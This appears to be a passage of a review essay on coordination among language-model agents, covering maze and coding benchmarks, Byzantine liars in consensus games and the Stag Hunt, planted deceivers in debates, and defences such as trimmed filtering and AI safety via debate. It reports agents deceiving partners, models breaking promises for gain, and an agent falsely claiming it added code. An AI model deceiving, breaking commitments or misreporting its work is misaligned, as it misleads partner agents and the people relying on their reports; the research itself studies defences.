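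Weak models also seemed to disagree less, perhaps because they went along with whatever their partner proposed, so fewer arguments are not necessarily a good sign. In one game, Gemini 2.5 Flash misread its own map and wrongly corrected GPT-4.1, which accepted the correction while advising caution. Grok-3-mini handled a similar mistake better. When it proposed a legal move, Gemini wrongly objected and suggested going back. Grok-3-mini went over the map information again and asked whether Gemini agreed, and Gemini then recognised its error. Challenging mistakes in this way may be one reason Grok-3-mini did so well with weaker partners.

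### What one opening message can do

Speaking order may matter because models imitate each other. When GPT-4.1-mini opened with a request about nearby cells, o3 partly copied its style. o3 still proposed a coordinate system, but it looked only for the next good step and no longer tried to establish the whole map.

Davidson and colleagues tested the effect of the opening by replacing a model partway through. In some games, o3 began with a weak model, and a second copy of that model replaced o3 after 2, 4, 6 or 8 turns. A single message from o3 substantially raised the scores of both GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Since o3 had seen only half of the map by then, it could not have revealed the route. It had supplied a coordinate system and a point of reference, which the weak models kept using.

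In other games, two copies of a weak model started and o3 later replaced one of them. The switch helped less the longer the weak models had been talking. Davidson and colleagues think o3 adopted their habits. But agreed moves are final, so some pairs had probably already made a mistake that o3 could not undo.

If the shop's agent and the courier's agent differ in ability, these results suggest that the more capable one should write first. A simpler solution might be to give every agent a standard opening message that defines its terms. That would need a separate test, because o3 wrote its message for the particular maze it was solving.

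### Moves, probabilities and free text

According to the theory of calibrated forecasts, two agents should do better by exchanging probabilities than by naming the move each prefers. Shi and colleagues tested this on similar mazes, keeping only those with a single correct route. The agents exchanged four messages before each move. They then took the move the last speaker thought most likely, and the maze ended if that move was wrong.

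Small transformers trained for the task behaved as the theory predicts. At one junction, the first network gave a 49% probability to moving right and 39% to moving down, the correct move. The second network, which saw the other half of the map, gave 89% to moving down. The first network then raised its probability for moving down to 99%.

Pretrained language models did not get this benefit automatically. Shi and colleagues tested GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini, each paired with a copy of itself, on 30 mazes with ten attempts at each. Stating probabilities worked slightly better than naming a move for GPT-4.1-mini, and about as well or worse for the other three. Shi and colleagues then trained their correction program on 100 mazes and applied it before the partner read the probabilities. After four messages, every model's average success rate was at least twice as high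 as with uncorrected probabilities.

A small improvement in the accuracy of each move can double the success rate. These mazes run from the top left corner to the bottom right, so a route needs at least ten correct moves in a row. If mistakes are independent, increasing the accuracy of each move from 80% to 86% raises the success rate on a ten-move route from 11% to 22%.

Part of the gain also has little to do with conversation. The correct move was down or right 97% of the time, so the program could help just by learning to discount up and left. Shi and colleagues tested this with a crude rule that replaced any forecast favouring up or left with an even split between down and right. The rule did about as well as the trained correction for GPT-5.4-nano, but the correction did slightly better for GPT-5 after several messages. That difference is the only sign in this comparison that the correction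 provided any more specific information.

Another way to get probabilities is to ask a model the same question ten times and send the share of answers that favour each move. This helped GPT-4.1-mini about as much as the correction did but did not help GPT-5.4-nano, and it requires ten times as many calls.

Free text did worst. GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5.4-nano solved almost no mazes when they sent their full responses, although GPT-5.4-nano solved more than 85% when it had the whole map. The evidence against dialogue is weakened because the agents saw only their partner's latest message. In the original experiment they could read the whole conversation, which makes it much easier to piece together a map. The result does show that a longer message is not necessarily more useful than four numbers.

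### Writing code together

Programming is a stricter test than mazes because the agents' separate work has to fit together when the code runs. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave pairs of agents 652 tasks in real software projects. Each agent had to add a different feature to the same code, in its own workspace, and could message its partner at any time. A program then merged the two sets of changes and ran the tests for both features. Pairs using GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded about 25% of the time, roughly half as often as a single agent adding both features.

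Messaging did not significantly raise the success rate of any of the five models tested, though agents spent up to 20% of their steps on it. It did reduce how often both agents edited the same lines. As in the mazes, the opening of the conversation mattered. Edits clashed in 29.4% of runs in which an agent stated a plan in the first turn, and in 51.5% of the others. But agents can agree on which lines each will edit without agreeing on what the code should do. In one run, the agents divided the lines successfully and still failed because they had never discussed the values their code should use.

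Khatua and colleagues also read 50 failed runs. They attribute 42% to agents not accounting for plans their partner had shared, 32% to broken commitments, and 26% to poor communication, such as unanswered questions. In one broken commitment, an agent promised to add a check at lines 100 to 104 and later said it had, but the check was missing from the merged code. Its partner could not see its workspace and so could not verify the claim.

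In a small test of 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. If each extra agent added its own feature, some of this fall came from having more features to get right. But if each feature succeeded independently at the rate implied by the two-agent result, success would be about 57% with three agents and 47% with four, so the larger groups did worse than the added features alone would explain.

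#### Requests from different people

The agents in *CooperBench* knew they had a partner, but agents that belong to different companies may not. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) studies that case with 155 pairs of requests. In "contradictory" pairs, both requests change the same code. For example, one developer might want a list sorted without regard to capital letters, while another wants an option to sort it in reverse. One piece of code can do both, but separate rewrites of the same line will clash. In "complementary" pairs, the two pieces of code have to connect, and they fail if, say, one returns a list where the other expects a dictionary.

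The table gives the share of tasks in which the final code met both requests. The open-weight figures are averages over three models, each run in two coding programs.

| Condition | Claude Opus 4.8, contradictory | Claude Opus 4.8, complementary | Open-weight models, contradictory | Open-weight models, complementary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 86% | 60% | 72% |
| Two agents, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% | 19% | 53% |
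| Two agents, aware but unable to talk | 26% | 60% | 19% | 58% |
| Two agents with messages | 20% | 63% | 24% | 66% |
| Two agents that also see each other's request | 56% | 83% | 48% | 71% |
| One agent after the other | 54% | 77% | 60% | 71% |

Messages recovered little of what the pairs lost, especially on contradictory tasks. The best messaging arrangement for Claude Opus 4.8, in which the agents had separate inboxes and were told to agree on each change before continuing, reached 32% and 77%. Seeing the partner's request helped much more. Either agent could have given its partner that information by copying its own request into its first message. But the agents that saw both requests were also told to solve both problems together, which may account for some of the improvement.

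A single Claude agent with access to the tests succeeded on 98% of contradictory tasks, while two agents with their own tests succeeded on 38%, so lack of programming skill does not explain the failures. In 58% of the failures on contradictory tasks, each agent's code passed its own tests but no way of combining the two worked. *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (2026) uses hidden tests to look for a subtler version of this failure, where the changes merge cleanly but the resulting program doesn't work correctly.

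Some pairs discussed the conflict and agreed on a correct joint design but still failed. Sometimes one agent used different variable names or reordered lines, so the edits no longer merged. In other cases, each agent left the merging to its partner, or both avoided the disputed code. Mediratta and colleagues note that these agents often tried to keep their commitments. To succeed, they also needed to agree on who would write which part and in exactly what form.

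Letting one agent finish before the other began, with no messages between them, worked far better than letting them exchange messages. The second agent could read what the first had written, which is more reliable than a description of what it intended to write. But this would be slow with hundreds of agents, and on contradictory tasks the second agent overwrote much of the first one's work in 23% of handovers. Showing agents the history of edits doubled the overall rate of overwriting, from 15% to 30%, apparently because they mistook the other agent's changes for failed attempts at their own task.

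Both agents in each of these pairs ran on the same model, and the main results in *CooperBench* also come from copies of the same model. In 53% of the failures on complementary tasks, the code merged without trouble but the two halves used different names, inputs or data formats. Mixed pairs might do worse, because two models from different developers probably choose the same name by default less often than two copies of one model do.

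## What one deceptive participant does to the exchange

The agents in the maze and coding experiments made mistakes, but none of them was trying to make the others fail. A Byzantine participant may say or do anything, including trying to make the others fail. The term comes from the Byzantine Generals Problem, which Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease posed in 1982. The problem is how a group can reach a common decision when some members behave arbitrarily or maliciously. The definition covers the worst case, so a group that can withstand a Byzantine member can also withstand one that is merely faulty.

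Suppose the shop's agent, the courier's agent and the warehouse's agent have to agree on a day to deliver a table, and the warehouse's agent is deceptive. It can block agreement by objecting to every day, so that the table never leaves the warehouse. This is an attack on what computer scientists call liveness, which means that a system eventually reaches a decision. The deceptive agent can also steer the other two into agreeing on Sunday, when nobody is at the shop. This is an attack on validity, which means that the decision meets the conditions for an acceptable one. The other two agents can tell when they have failed to agree, but an agreement on Sunday looks like any other until the van arrives.

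Most experiments use a weaker liar than the definition allows, with a fixed script or a single goal. Promises can also fail when no participant has been set up to lie. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) reports that frontier models break public promises for their own gain, mostly without recognising in their written reasoning that they are doing so.

### Settling on a number

In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked agents to agree on a whole number. Each honest agent starts with a random number from 0 to 50 and has no stake in which number the group chooses. In every round, each agent announces a number and a reason to all the others, then votes to stop or continue. The game ends when two-thirds vote to stop, or after 50 rounds. The group succeeds if all the honest agents hold the same number and at least one of them started with it.

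Even without a liar, only 41.6% of 600 runs succeeded. Qwen3-14B succeeded in 67.4% of its runs and Qwen3-8B in 15.8%. Groups of four succeeded more often (46.6%) than groups of sixteen (33.3%). All the agents see the same announcements, so they could agree immediately by adopting the lowest number. But each would have to expect the others to use that rule, and many groups ran out of time.

Even when there were no liars, Qwen3-14B succeeded less often if the instructions warned that liars might be present (59.1% of runs, compared with 75.4% without the warning). Berdoz and colleagues attribute the gap to the mention of liars. However, the instructions without the warning said that every agent was honest, so part of the gap may come from that reassurance.

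The next experiment added one to four liars to a group of eight honest copies of Qwen3-14B, with 25 runs for each number of liars. A single liar made the rate of successful agreement collapse. In most failed runs, the honest agents reached no agreement; they rarely settled on an invalid number. The liars could not have blocked agreement by voting, because even against four liars the eight honest agents had the required two-thirds of the votes.

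This doesn't show that liars generally prevent agreement rather than influence what the group agrees on. The liars had instructions to keep the honest agents from agreeing and won if the deadline passed without agreement, but they had no instructions to promote a particular number. The honest agents' instructions may have made stalling worse. One rule required all agents to propose the same number, although the stated condition for winning covered only the honest ones. An agent that followed the rule literally would have waited for the liar to join. Berdoz and colleagues also tested only one model family and one deceptive strategy, and each liar had to send the same message to everyone.

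### A broken promise in the Stag Hunt

In *Byzantine Cheap Talk*, El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou (2026) did mix model families. They used Madmoun and Lahlou's four-player Stag Hunt with one-word messages and the same four models (Mixtral, Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek). In each game, they replaced one or two of the models with a simple script that always broadcast "stag" and then hunted hare. Hunting stag pays only if all four players do it, so the rules guarantee a group success rate of 0%. The honest players' reactions over the five rounds are more informative, and the table shows how many of them hunted stag, based on 20 games per row.

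| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No liar | 98% | 91% | 86% | 86% | 85% |
| One liar | 98% | 43% | 43% | 27% | 38% |
| Two liars | 100% | 23% | 30% | 30% | 33% |
| One liar that keeps its word half the time | 97% | 62% | 50% | 48% | 48% |

The fall from 98% to 43% mostly reflects a difference between model families. After the first betrayal, Mixtral hunted hare for the rest of the game in all 13 games it played as an honest player, and DeepSeek did the same in all 19 of its games. Qwen did so in only 2 of 15 and Llama in 3 of 13. If Mixtral and DeepSeek always switched to hare and Qwen and Llama never did, 28 of the 60 honest players (47%) would still be hunting stag.

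Players that gave up on stag averaged 2.42 points per round, while those that kept hunting it averaged 0.45. When a liar never hunts stag, persisting can't restore cooperation, so hare is the better choice. Yet in one game, after four rounds of losses, Qwen reasoned that "repeated use of cooperative words might indicate a growing trust among the players". It was still treating the word "stag" as evidence, although the word no longer predicted what the liar would do.

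When the liar sometimes kept its word, much of the three honest players' loss came from the breakdown of trust among themselves. If all three had kept hunting stag, each would have averaged 5 points per round, more than the 3 from hunting hare, but they averaged 2.37. No player could have fixed this alone, because with this liar, stag is worth hunting only if the other two honest players both hunt it more than 60% of the time.

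A model's reaction to betrayal can also change from group to group. In two other groups of four, GPT-4o was classified as giving up in all 27 games it played honestly. In groups of five and six, it gave up in only 10 of 27. El Mir and colleagues mark it as consistent in both sets of results, but as opposite types. In 12 of the four-player games, GPT-4o hunted hare from the first round, before anyone had lied, so its classification there partly reflects caution. Someone choosing a model for its resistance to exploitation would have to test it in a group like the one where it will work.

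### What suspicion costs

El Mir and colleagues also limited which messages the players could see in games with no liar. In a ring, each player saw only the words of two neighbours. In a star, one central player saw every word and the others saw only the central player's. When the instructions explained these limits, all four players hunted stag in 5% of rounds in the ring and none in the star. When the instructions didn't mention the limits, they did so in 100% of rounds in the ring and 80% in the star. El Mir and colleagues conclude that reasoning about hidden information destroyed cooperation, rather than the missing information itself.

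The comparison can't support that conclusion because the two versions differed in other ways. The silent version also left out the number of players and hid the past actions of players who were out of view. The other version told players to consider what unseen players might have said and asked whether it was safe to cooperate, which strongly hints that it might not be. Even when everyone could see every message, all four players hunted stag in 70% of rounds under one set of instructions and 100% under the other.

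The limits also make it hard to judge the effect of a liar in the star. Honest players hunted stag only 24% of the time with no liar. A liar away from the centre made no visible difference (28%), while with a liar at the centre the rate was 13%.

Both experiments still suggest that suspicion can prevent a group from agreeing even when nobody is lying. That is awkward for designers, because an obvious defence against deception is to warn the agents about it. Cui and colleagues used such a warning in a debate method that improved accuracy, but their models did not need to agree. A warning probably does more harm when the agents have to match each other's choices.

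### Deceivers that give reasons

A deceiver limited to one-word messages can only make a false promise, but one that writes freely can argue. *MultiAgent Collaboration Attack* (2024) measures such a deceiver's influence in debate by how much the group's accuracy falls and how much its agreement with the deceiver rises. Using both measures helps distinguish persuasion from confusion, in which the group becomes less accurate without agreeing more with the deceiver.

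Wolf, Yoon and Bogunovic (2025), in *This Is Your Doge, If It Please You*, studied a mixture of seven models. Three models answer, three more read those answers and write their own, and a final model combines the results. The score on open questions was the percentage of answers that a judging model preferred over a reference model's, adjusted for length. Llama-3.1-70B scored 38.1% alone and 49.2% as the final model in the mixture. One deceiver among the seven erased the whole gain, lowering the mixture's score to 37.9%.

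The damage was greater when the models held different pieces of information. In one test, the final model answered questions about a text it could not see, and each of the others had only part of that text. Accuracy was 92.8% when all were honest and 44.3% with one deceiver, the worst case that Wolf and colleagues found. When all the others had the whole text, and so could contradict a lie about it, one deceiver reduced accuracy only from 97.4% to 87.8%, though this test also used a different final model.

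Wolf and colleagues also separated deception from honest error. They told one model that a wrong answer was right, and it argued for that answer in good faith while the other models had the whole text. This reduced accuracy by only 1 point, to 96.4%. The deceiver did more harm because it could invent evidence and argue against the right answer. In the version with the divided text, removing the deceiver's message raised accuracy by 15 to 45 points, even though the other models also lost its part of the text.

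In this arrangement, answers go only one way, and no model can question the deceiver. A two-way discussion might expose the deceiver.

#### A false fact in an open discussion

In *Believed but Not Said*, Huang, Zou and colleagues (2026) had ten copies of a model discuss a factual question, such as a painter's birthplace, for 16 rounds. After each round, they privately asked each honest agent for its answer. Without a deceiver, 0.6% of the honest agents ended with the false answer. That rose to 44.8% with one deceiver repeating it and 60.5% with three. The results varied widely between the six models tested, none of which was among the most capable available.

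Adding honest agents barely helped. On the same questions, an honest agent alone with a deceiver ended with the false answer 45.6% of the time, compared with 39.3% when the group also included eight other honest agents. That difference could be due to chance.

The honest agents seem to have helped the false answer spread. With three deceivers, those that still gave the right answer in private contradicted the false one in only 61.9% of their turns. Those that had adopted the false answer also seem to have influenced the rest. An agent had a 9% chance of adopting it in a given round if no other honest agent had, and a 66% chance if at least five had. Estornell and Liu's formula would predict a rise like this, because it treats each repetition of a claim as new evidence.

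A person reading the transcript would underestimate the damage. With three deceivers, honest agents gave the false answer privately after 51.6% of their turns but endorsed it publicly in only 19.7%. Huang and colleagues had asked the agents to draw on the discussion when answering privately, so some might merely have been reporting what the group had said. But when the researchers asked for the agents' own view instead, the share of false answers at the end fell only from 58.8% to 53.1%.

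Being able to answer a question correctly did little to protect a model from deception. Hy3 and GPT-OSS-120B could each correctly answer 85% of one set of factual questions. With three deceivers in the exchange, Hy3 abandoned 25% of those correct answers and GPT-OSS-120B abandoned 80%.

#### A false witness among stronger models

*When Truth Is Distributed* (Yan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok-4.5, each in groups of five copies. Each agent saw some of an object's movements, and together the five had enough information to work out where it ended up. When all five were honest, a majority found the right place in 72.5% of runs. When an agent that had seen the last movement lied about it, that fell to 14.2%. Both figures exclude that agent's own vote, so the drop came from the lie's effect on the other four. Grok-4.5 did best in the honest groups and worst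 in the deceived ones.

About half of the failures with a liar ended without a majority, and about half ended with a majority for the false location. So this liar both prevented agreement and led groups to the wrong answer. Unlike the liars in the number game, it had a particular false story to defend.

About 85% of the final gap between honest and deceived groups had appeared before the discussion, once the agents had read each other's opening statements. Discussion then raised correct majorities by 10.8 points in the honest groups and false majorities by 15.8 points in the deceived ones. In a further test with GPT-5.5, the key witness left before the discussion. The others found the right place in 93 of 120 runs when the witness had given no information before leaving, but in only 37 when it had given its false account, which was close to the result when the lying witness stayed.

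The listeners may have been reasonable to believe the liar. In some stories, the liar invented a further movement after the real last one. Such a claim need not contradict anything the honest witness saw, so an agent that assumes everyone is honest should believe it. These stories did the most damage. The three agents who had not seen the last movement also often endorsed the key witness's account when it was true, in 61.4% of their statements, compared with 70.7% when it was false.

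Yan and colleagues also added three observers with no evidence of their own to the discussion. Majorities for the false location fell by 90%, but correct majorities fell too. With the observers present, the deceptive participant blocked agreement instead of steering the group to a wrong one, which is an improvement only if a wrong agreement is worse than none.

A deceiver can also learn from experience. *Persuasion from Within* (Ju, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found that a trained deceiver did more harm than a scripted one in both a number game and a debate. But training the honest agents against it largely removed the effect.

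### Whether mixed groups resist better

A group of different models may resist deception better than a group of copies, because an argument that misleads one model may not mislead another. The Stag Hunt results show that model families can react to the same lie in opposite ways, and *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) reports that how well a frontier model persuades or deceives depends on the other model and the setting. But most of this research can't establish whether mixed groups resist better, because Huang and colleagues and Yan and colleagues tested only copies of one model, while El Mir and colleagues and Wolf and colleagues mixed models but had no comparable groups of copies.

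*Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers* makes the comparison directly, in debates among three agents. It counts how often at least one honest agent was wrong by the end on problems that every honest agent got right at the start. In the last column, GPT-oss-120b replaces one of the two honest copies, while the deceptive agent remains.

| Model and problems | Three honest copies | Two honest copies and a lying copy | One honest copy, GPT-oss-120b and a lying copy |
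|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B, hard mathematics | 13.6% | 30.8% | 6.1% |
| GPT-4.1, hard mathematics | 8.7% | 9.1% | 5.4% |
| GPT-4.1, science | 0.4% | 7.3% | 2.6% |

The first column shows that groups lose some right answers even without a liar, as Wynn and colleagues also found. With a liar present, the mixed groups lost fewer right answers in all three cases. But GPT-oss-120b may be better at these problems than the model it replaced. The last column also counts GPT-oss-120b's own answers, so the figure could fall even if the remaining copy of Llama were as easy to mislead as before. The study did not include a group of GPT-oss-120b copies with a liar, which would show whether the improvement required a mixture.

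A newcomer from another family may itself be the liar. Three honest copies of Llama ended with 42% of their answers right. With an honest GPT-oss-120b in place of one copy, the figure was 71%, and with a deceptive one, 22%. The study offers a rule for deciding when to take the risk. Adding a newcomer is worthwhile if the probability that it is deceptive is below

$$q^* = \frac{\text{gain from an honest newcomer}}{\text{gain from an honest newcomer} + \text{loss from a deceptive one}}.$$

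The study measures the gain and loss by the share of changed answers that ended up wrong. That share was 89.1% with the copies, 35.2% with the honest newcomer and 90.0% with the deceptive one, so $q^*$ is 53.9/54.8, or 98%. By this measure, it would be worth admitting a newcomer that is 95% likely to be deceptive. But the measure misses most of the harm because it ignores how often agents change their answers. With the deceptive newcomer, the honest agents did so 44% of the time instead of 12%. If the gain and loss are measured by final accuracy, they are 29 and 20 points, so $q^*$ is 59%.

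How much a particular model helps probably also depends on the question. GPT-oss-120b steadied the mathematics debates but gave up 80% of the facts it knew in Huang and colleagues' discussions. It faced three deceivers there, and its only allies were copies of itself. It also couldn't look up a painter's birthplace, whereas a model can work through a mathematics problem again. Whether a model can check a claim may matter more than which company developed it.

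No one has yet shown that mixing model families in itself makes a group harder to deceive. A fair test would group an honest model with a deceptive one and a third model, either a copy of the honest model or an equally accurate model from another family. It would score only the original honest model's answers, on some questions the models can check and some they can't.

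## What coordination would need in order to withstand deception

A single liar made agreement collapse in the groups that Berdoz and colleagues tested. Yet eight honest agents joined by up to three liars can always agree on a number if the honest agents follow a suitable procedure. Computer scientists and economists have designed many such safeguards, but each depends on an assumption that a group of language models may not meet.

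### Enough honest participants

The classical result concerns $N$ agents, of which $B$ are Byzantine. If every agent can message every other directly, a procedure that guarantees exact agreement exists only if

$$N \ge 3B + 1.$$

A group therefore needs at least four members to withstand one liar. To see why three are too few, suppose the shop's agent announces a delivery day to the courier's agent and the warehouse's agent. If the shop's agent is honest, the other two must act on the day it named, and if it is lying, they must at least act on the same day as each other.

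The courier's agent hears "Thursday" from the shop's agent, but the warehouse's agent says it heard "Friday". Either the warehouse's agent is lying, or the shop's agent told them different days. The courier's agent can't tell which, so it has to choose Thursday in case the shop's agent is honest. But if the shop's agent did name two days, the warehouse's agent has to choose Friday for the same reason, so the two honest agents disagree. With a fourth agent, the three listeners can compare what they heard and follow the majority.

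Lamport, Shostak and Pease also showed that this limit disappears if agents can sign messages so that nobody can forge them. The warehouse's agent then could not misquote the shop's agent.

When agents can't all message each other, they also need enough separate routes between them. Let $\kappa$ be the smallest number of agents whose removal would disconnect the network. The group can tolerate $B$ liars only if $B < \kappa/2$. A star has $\kappa = 1$, because removing the central agent disconnects it, and a ring has $\kappa = 2$, so neither can guarantee agreement with even one liar.

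#### Trimming the extremes

The limit implies that a procedure exists, and the main part of one is a simple filter. Each agent sorts the numbers it has received and discards the $B$ lowest and the $B$ highest. Suppose seven agents propose 0, 20, 21, 22, 23, 24 and 50, and up to two of them are lying. Discarding two numbers from each end leaves 21, 22 and 23.

The filter does not identify the liars, so in this example it discards the honest proposals 20 and 24 along with 0 and 50. But any lie that survives has at least $B$ numbers above it and $B$ below. At most $B$ numbers are lies, including this one, so at least one number on each side is honest. No liar can therefore move the group outside the range of honest proposals.

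The filter also works against liars that tell different agents different things. Suppose both liars send 0 to one honest agent and 50 to another, and each honest agent moves to the average of what it keeps. The first agent keeps 20, 21 and 22 and moves to 21, and the second keeps 22, 23 and 24 and moves to 23. Without the filter, they would have moved to about 16 and 30, further apart than any two honest agents were at the start.

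#### A test with language models

In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, Anand and Pappas (2026) tested language models with and without this filter. Fifteen honest copies of Llama-3.2-3B had to agree on a whole number from 0 to 50 while a varying number of liars tried to prevent agreement. With two liars and the temperature (which controls how random a model's answers are) at 0.5, the honest agents agreed in 10% of trials without the filter and 100% with it.

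Each of those figures comes from ten trials, and the 10% is probably too low. In other runs at the same temperature with two liars, agreement without the filter ranged from 20% to 70%. With the filter, agreement was 90% or 100% in every condition reported for these ablations, so the filter clearly helps, though the size of the benefit is uncertain.

It is less clear that the filter's benefit came from removing lies. In a group with no liars, agreement rose from 60% to 100% when Anand and Pappas set the filter to discard six numbers from each end. The filter evidently also helps by showing the models a narrower range of numbers, which makes it easier for them to settle on one.

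The liars were also easy to stop. They were told to push towards the ends of the range, where the filter removes numbers automatically, and were not told about the filter. Anand and Pappas acknowledge that a liar proposing numbers inside the honest range could evade it. Each liar also had to send everyone the same number, so the experiment did not include liars that name different days to different partners, which are the reason for the one-third limit. That may be why the filter kept working with more liars than the theory allows.

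Keeping the outcome within the range of honest proposals is also not always enough. If one honest agent proposes a delivery at eight in the morning and another proposes six in the evening, one o'clock is within that range, but the delivery would fail if the shop were closed for lunch.

### Filtering sentences

Most messages between agents, such as "use the back lane" and "cancel the delivery", can't be ordered from lowest to highest, so there are no extremes to trim. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) gets around this by having each agent score its own answer and every answer it receives from 0 to 1 for correctness. The agent discards up to a fixed number of the worst answers that scored below its own, then reads the rest and revises its answer.

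It is important that the reader does the scoring. An earlier method relied on each agent's stated confidence, which a liar can set to the maximum. Lee and colleagues compared the two methods in groups of seven with such a liar. On 100 mathematics problems, with every agent connected to every other, the accuracy of the four GPT-4o-mini agents fell from 81% to 50% under the earlier method and from 81% to 78% under the new one. On a set of competition problems, the accuracy of four copies of GPT-5.6 Sol facing three liars fell from 100% to 10% under the earlier method and to 93% under the new one.

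The last result is impressive for limiting the damage, but those four agents would have solved every problem if they had ignored everyone else. Talking was worthwhile in a group of small Qwen models, where the filter let the stronger agents improve from 68% to 72% and the weaker ones from 42% to 55%. The process took 91 model calls per question, because each of the seven agents makes one call to answer, then one to score and one to revise in each of six rounds.

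The method works only if agents can recognise a wrong answer. If an agent can't check an answer for itself, scoring it amounts to deciding whether to believe it, so a well-argued lie could score higher than the truth and pass the filter. These tests did not include lies written to persuade, since the liars repeated a weak model's answers with false confidence. Lee and colleagues also point out that an overconfident agent may discard the correct answers it most needs.

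Another option is to leave the scoring to a separate panel. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo and Park, 2025) combines several evaluators' scores using the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. When each evaluator gives a single number, this is the ordinary median. If three honest evaluators give an answer 7, 8 and 8 and two liars give it 0, the average is 4.6 but the median is 7. This protects the score as long as most of the evaluators are honest, but it does not help if the honest ones are fooled.

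### Faults that occur separately

The number $B$ counts faulty agents, and it is easy to underestimate when agents have something in common. Seven agents can tolerate two liars among them. If three of the seven run on the same model, and someone finds a message that makes that model deceive its partners, all three lie at once and the guarantee no longer holds.

Suppose a group of seven agents can tolerate two faults, and each model has a 5% chance of being compromised. If the agents all use unrelated models, the chance of three or more faults is about 0.4%. If three of them share a model, the chance is about 5%, or 13 times as high, because compromising that one model causes three faults.

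A cautious designer would therefore ask what happens if one developer's models all fail together. If each developer supplies $k$ agents and there are $D$ developers, the group has $Dk$ agents and must tolerate $k$ faults:

$$Dk \ge 3k + 1.$$

This requires at least four developers, however many agents each one supplies. Three developers with 100 agents each would not be enough.

Models from four different developers may still fail together. Models from different families often make the same mistakes, and they may also be deceived by the same message or depend on the same search engine. The measurements of shared errors come from ordinary questions, so they don't show how often a single attack would compromise several families. Researchers could test this by finding messages that turn one model against its partners and trying them on the other models.

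The limit also protects agreement and not truth, so even a perfect procedure will not correct a mistake that all the honest agents share.

### Claims that someone can check

An agent that can check a claim does not have to trust the speaker. Checking is easy when the claim is short, but a partner may offer a plan too long or too technical for anyone to examine in full. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a zero-sum debate between two AI systems before a judge who is weaker than either.

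Suppose Alice, the shop's agent, claims that 1,024 deliveries cost £61,000 in total. Bob, the courier's agent, says she is wrong, and the judge has no time to add up the invoices. Alice has to state separate totals for the first 512 deliveries and the last 512. If her overall figure is wrong, either the two totals don't add up to it or at least one of them is wrong, and Bob picks a wrong one. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After ten splits, they disagree about a single invoice, which the judge can read. If Alice is honest, every total she gives is correct and Bob can't win.

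Irving and colleagues use this kind of argument to show that, if both debaters play perfectly, debate lets a weak judge settle any question that a computer could answer with a reasonable amount of memory, however long the computation took. The judge only has to do a quick check at the end.

The proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. Outside the proof, the proposal depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues treat as a claim to test. They ran a test with pictures of handwritten digits, in which the judge, a small image classifier, could see only six pixels. When the pixels were random, the judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, and the liar had to commit to a false digit in advance, the honest debater won 88.9% of the time. Without that commitment, the honest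 debater won 74.4% of the time, because the liar could switch to a different false digit during the game.

In the experiment by Irving and colleagues, the lying agent could choose which pixels to reveal but could not forge them. They accept that debate is useless when the evidence stays hidden, as when two people argue about a coin toss that nobody else will ever see. Debate therefore can't settle much of what commercial agents lie about. For example, if only Alice knows how urgently the shop needs the table, no amount of questioning will turn up a document, such as an invoice, that settles the matter.

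Debate also requires the agents to be opponents, but agents that coordinate are partners. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters for honesty and rejected the idea, because two agents that can both win could agree on a consistent lie. If the shop's agent and the courier's agent would both profit from overcharging a customer, neither has a reason to expose the other. The customer would need a critic that gains from finding the overcharge.

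#### Arguments that hide their flaw

A dishonest debater can also split an argument so that nobody can find the mistake. Suppose Alice claims that a very large number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows both debaters that it is not prime, but finding its factors could take longer than either of them has. Alice divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that each range contains no factors. Bob knows that one of her claims is false but can't tell which, so he loses.

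*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes Bob's task. Alice, the prover, still splits her claim into subclaims, but Bob, the estimator, only states the probability that each is true. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether his probability is too high or too low, and she gains only if she is right.

If one of ten subclaims is false and neither Alice nor Bob can tell which, Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. Whichever one Alice picks is probably true, so his estimate is off by only 0.1 and she gains little. If she hides the flaw again at the next level, his error is at most 0.01. Alice can no longer win by making an argument so complicated that she doesn't understand it herself.

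Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover with comparable compute, and that an honest prover can win against any estimator, but only if it can find a stable argument whose subclaims it can answer. An argument has stability $\rho$ if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most $\rho\varepsilon$. A chain of ten steps that must all hold has $\rho = 10$. A conclusion that needs the support of a majority of studies, and has the support of two-thirds, has $\rho = 4$. The protocol rejects correct arguments if they are too fragile. This is sensible if accepting a false plan is worse than losing a good one.

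The guarantees weaken quickly as arguments grow. For an argument with $d$ levels, an honest prover is guaranteed an average reward of at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$. With three levels, this minimum is 1/256 for $\rho = 4$ and 1/10,000 for $\rho = 10$. The bound on the estimator's computation includes a factor of $2^{3q}$ for $q$ subclaims at each step, which is 512 for three subclaims and over a billion for ten. So "comparable" is accurate only when Alice splits each claim into a few parts.

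An earlier version of the main theorem was also wrong because it defined stability incorrectly. Three researchers found and fixed the error, then became co-authors of the paper. Even the corrected theorem is not evidence about how language models would behave, though Brown-Cohen and colleagues do note some positive signs from experiments with simpler debates, in which language models served as both debaters and judges.

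### A reason to report honestly

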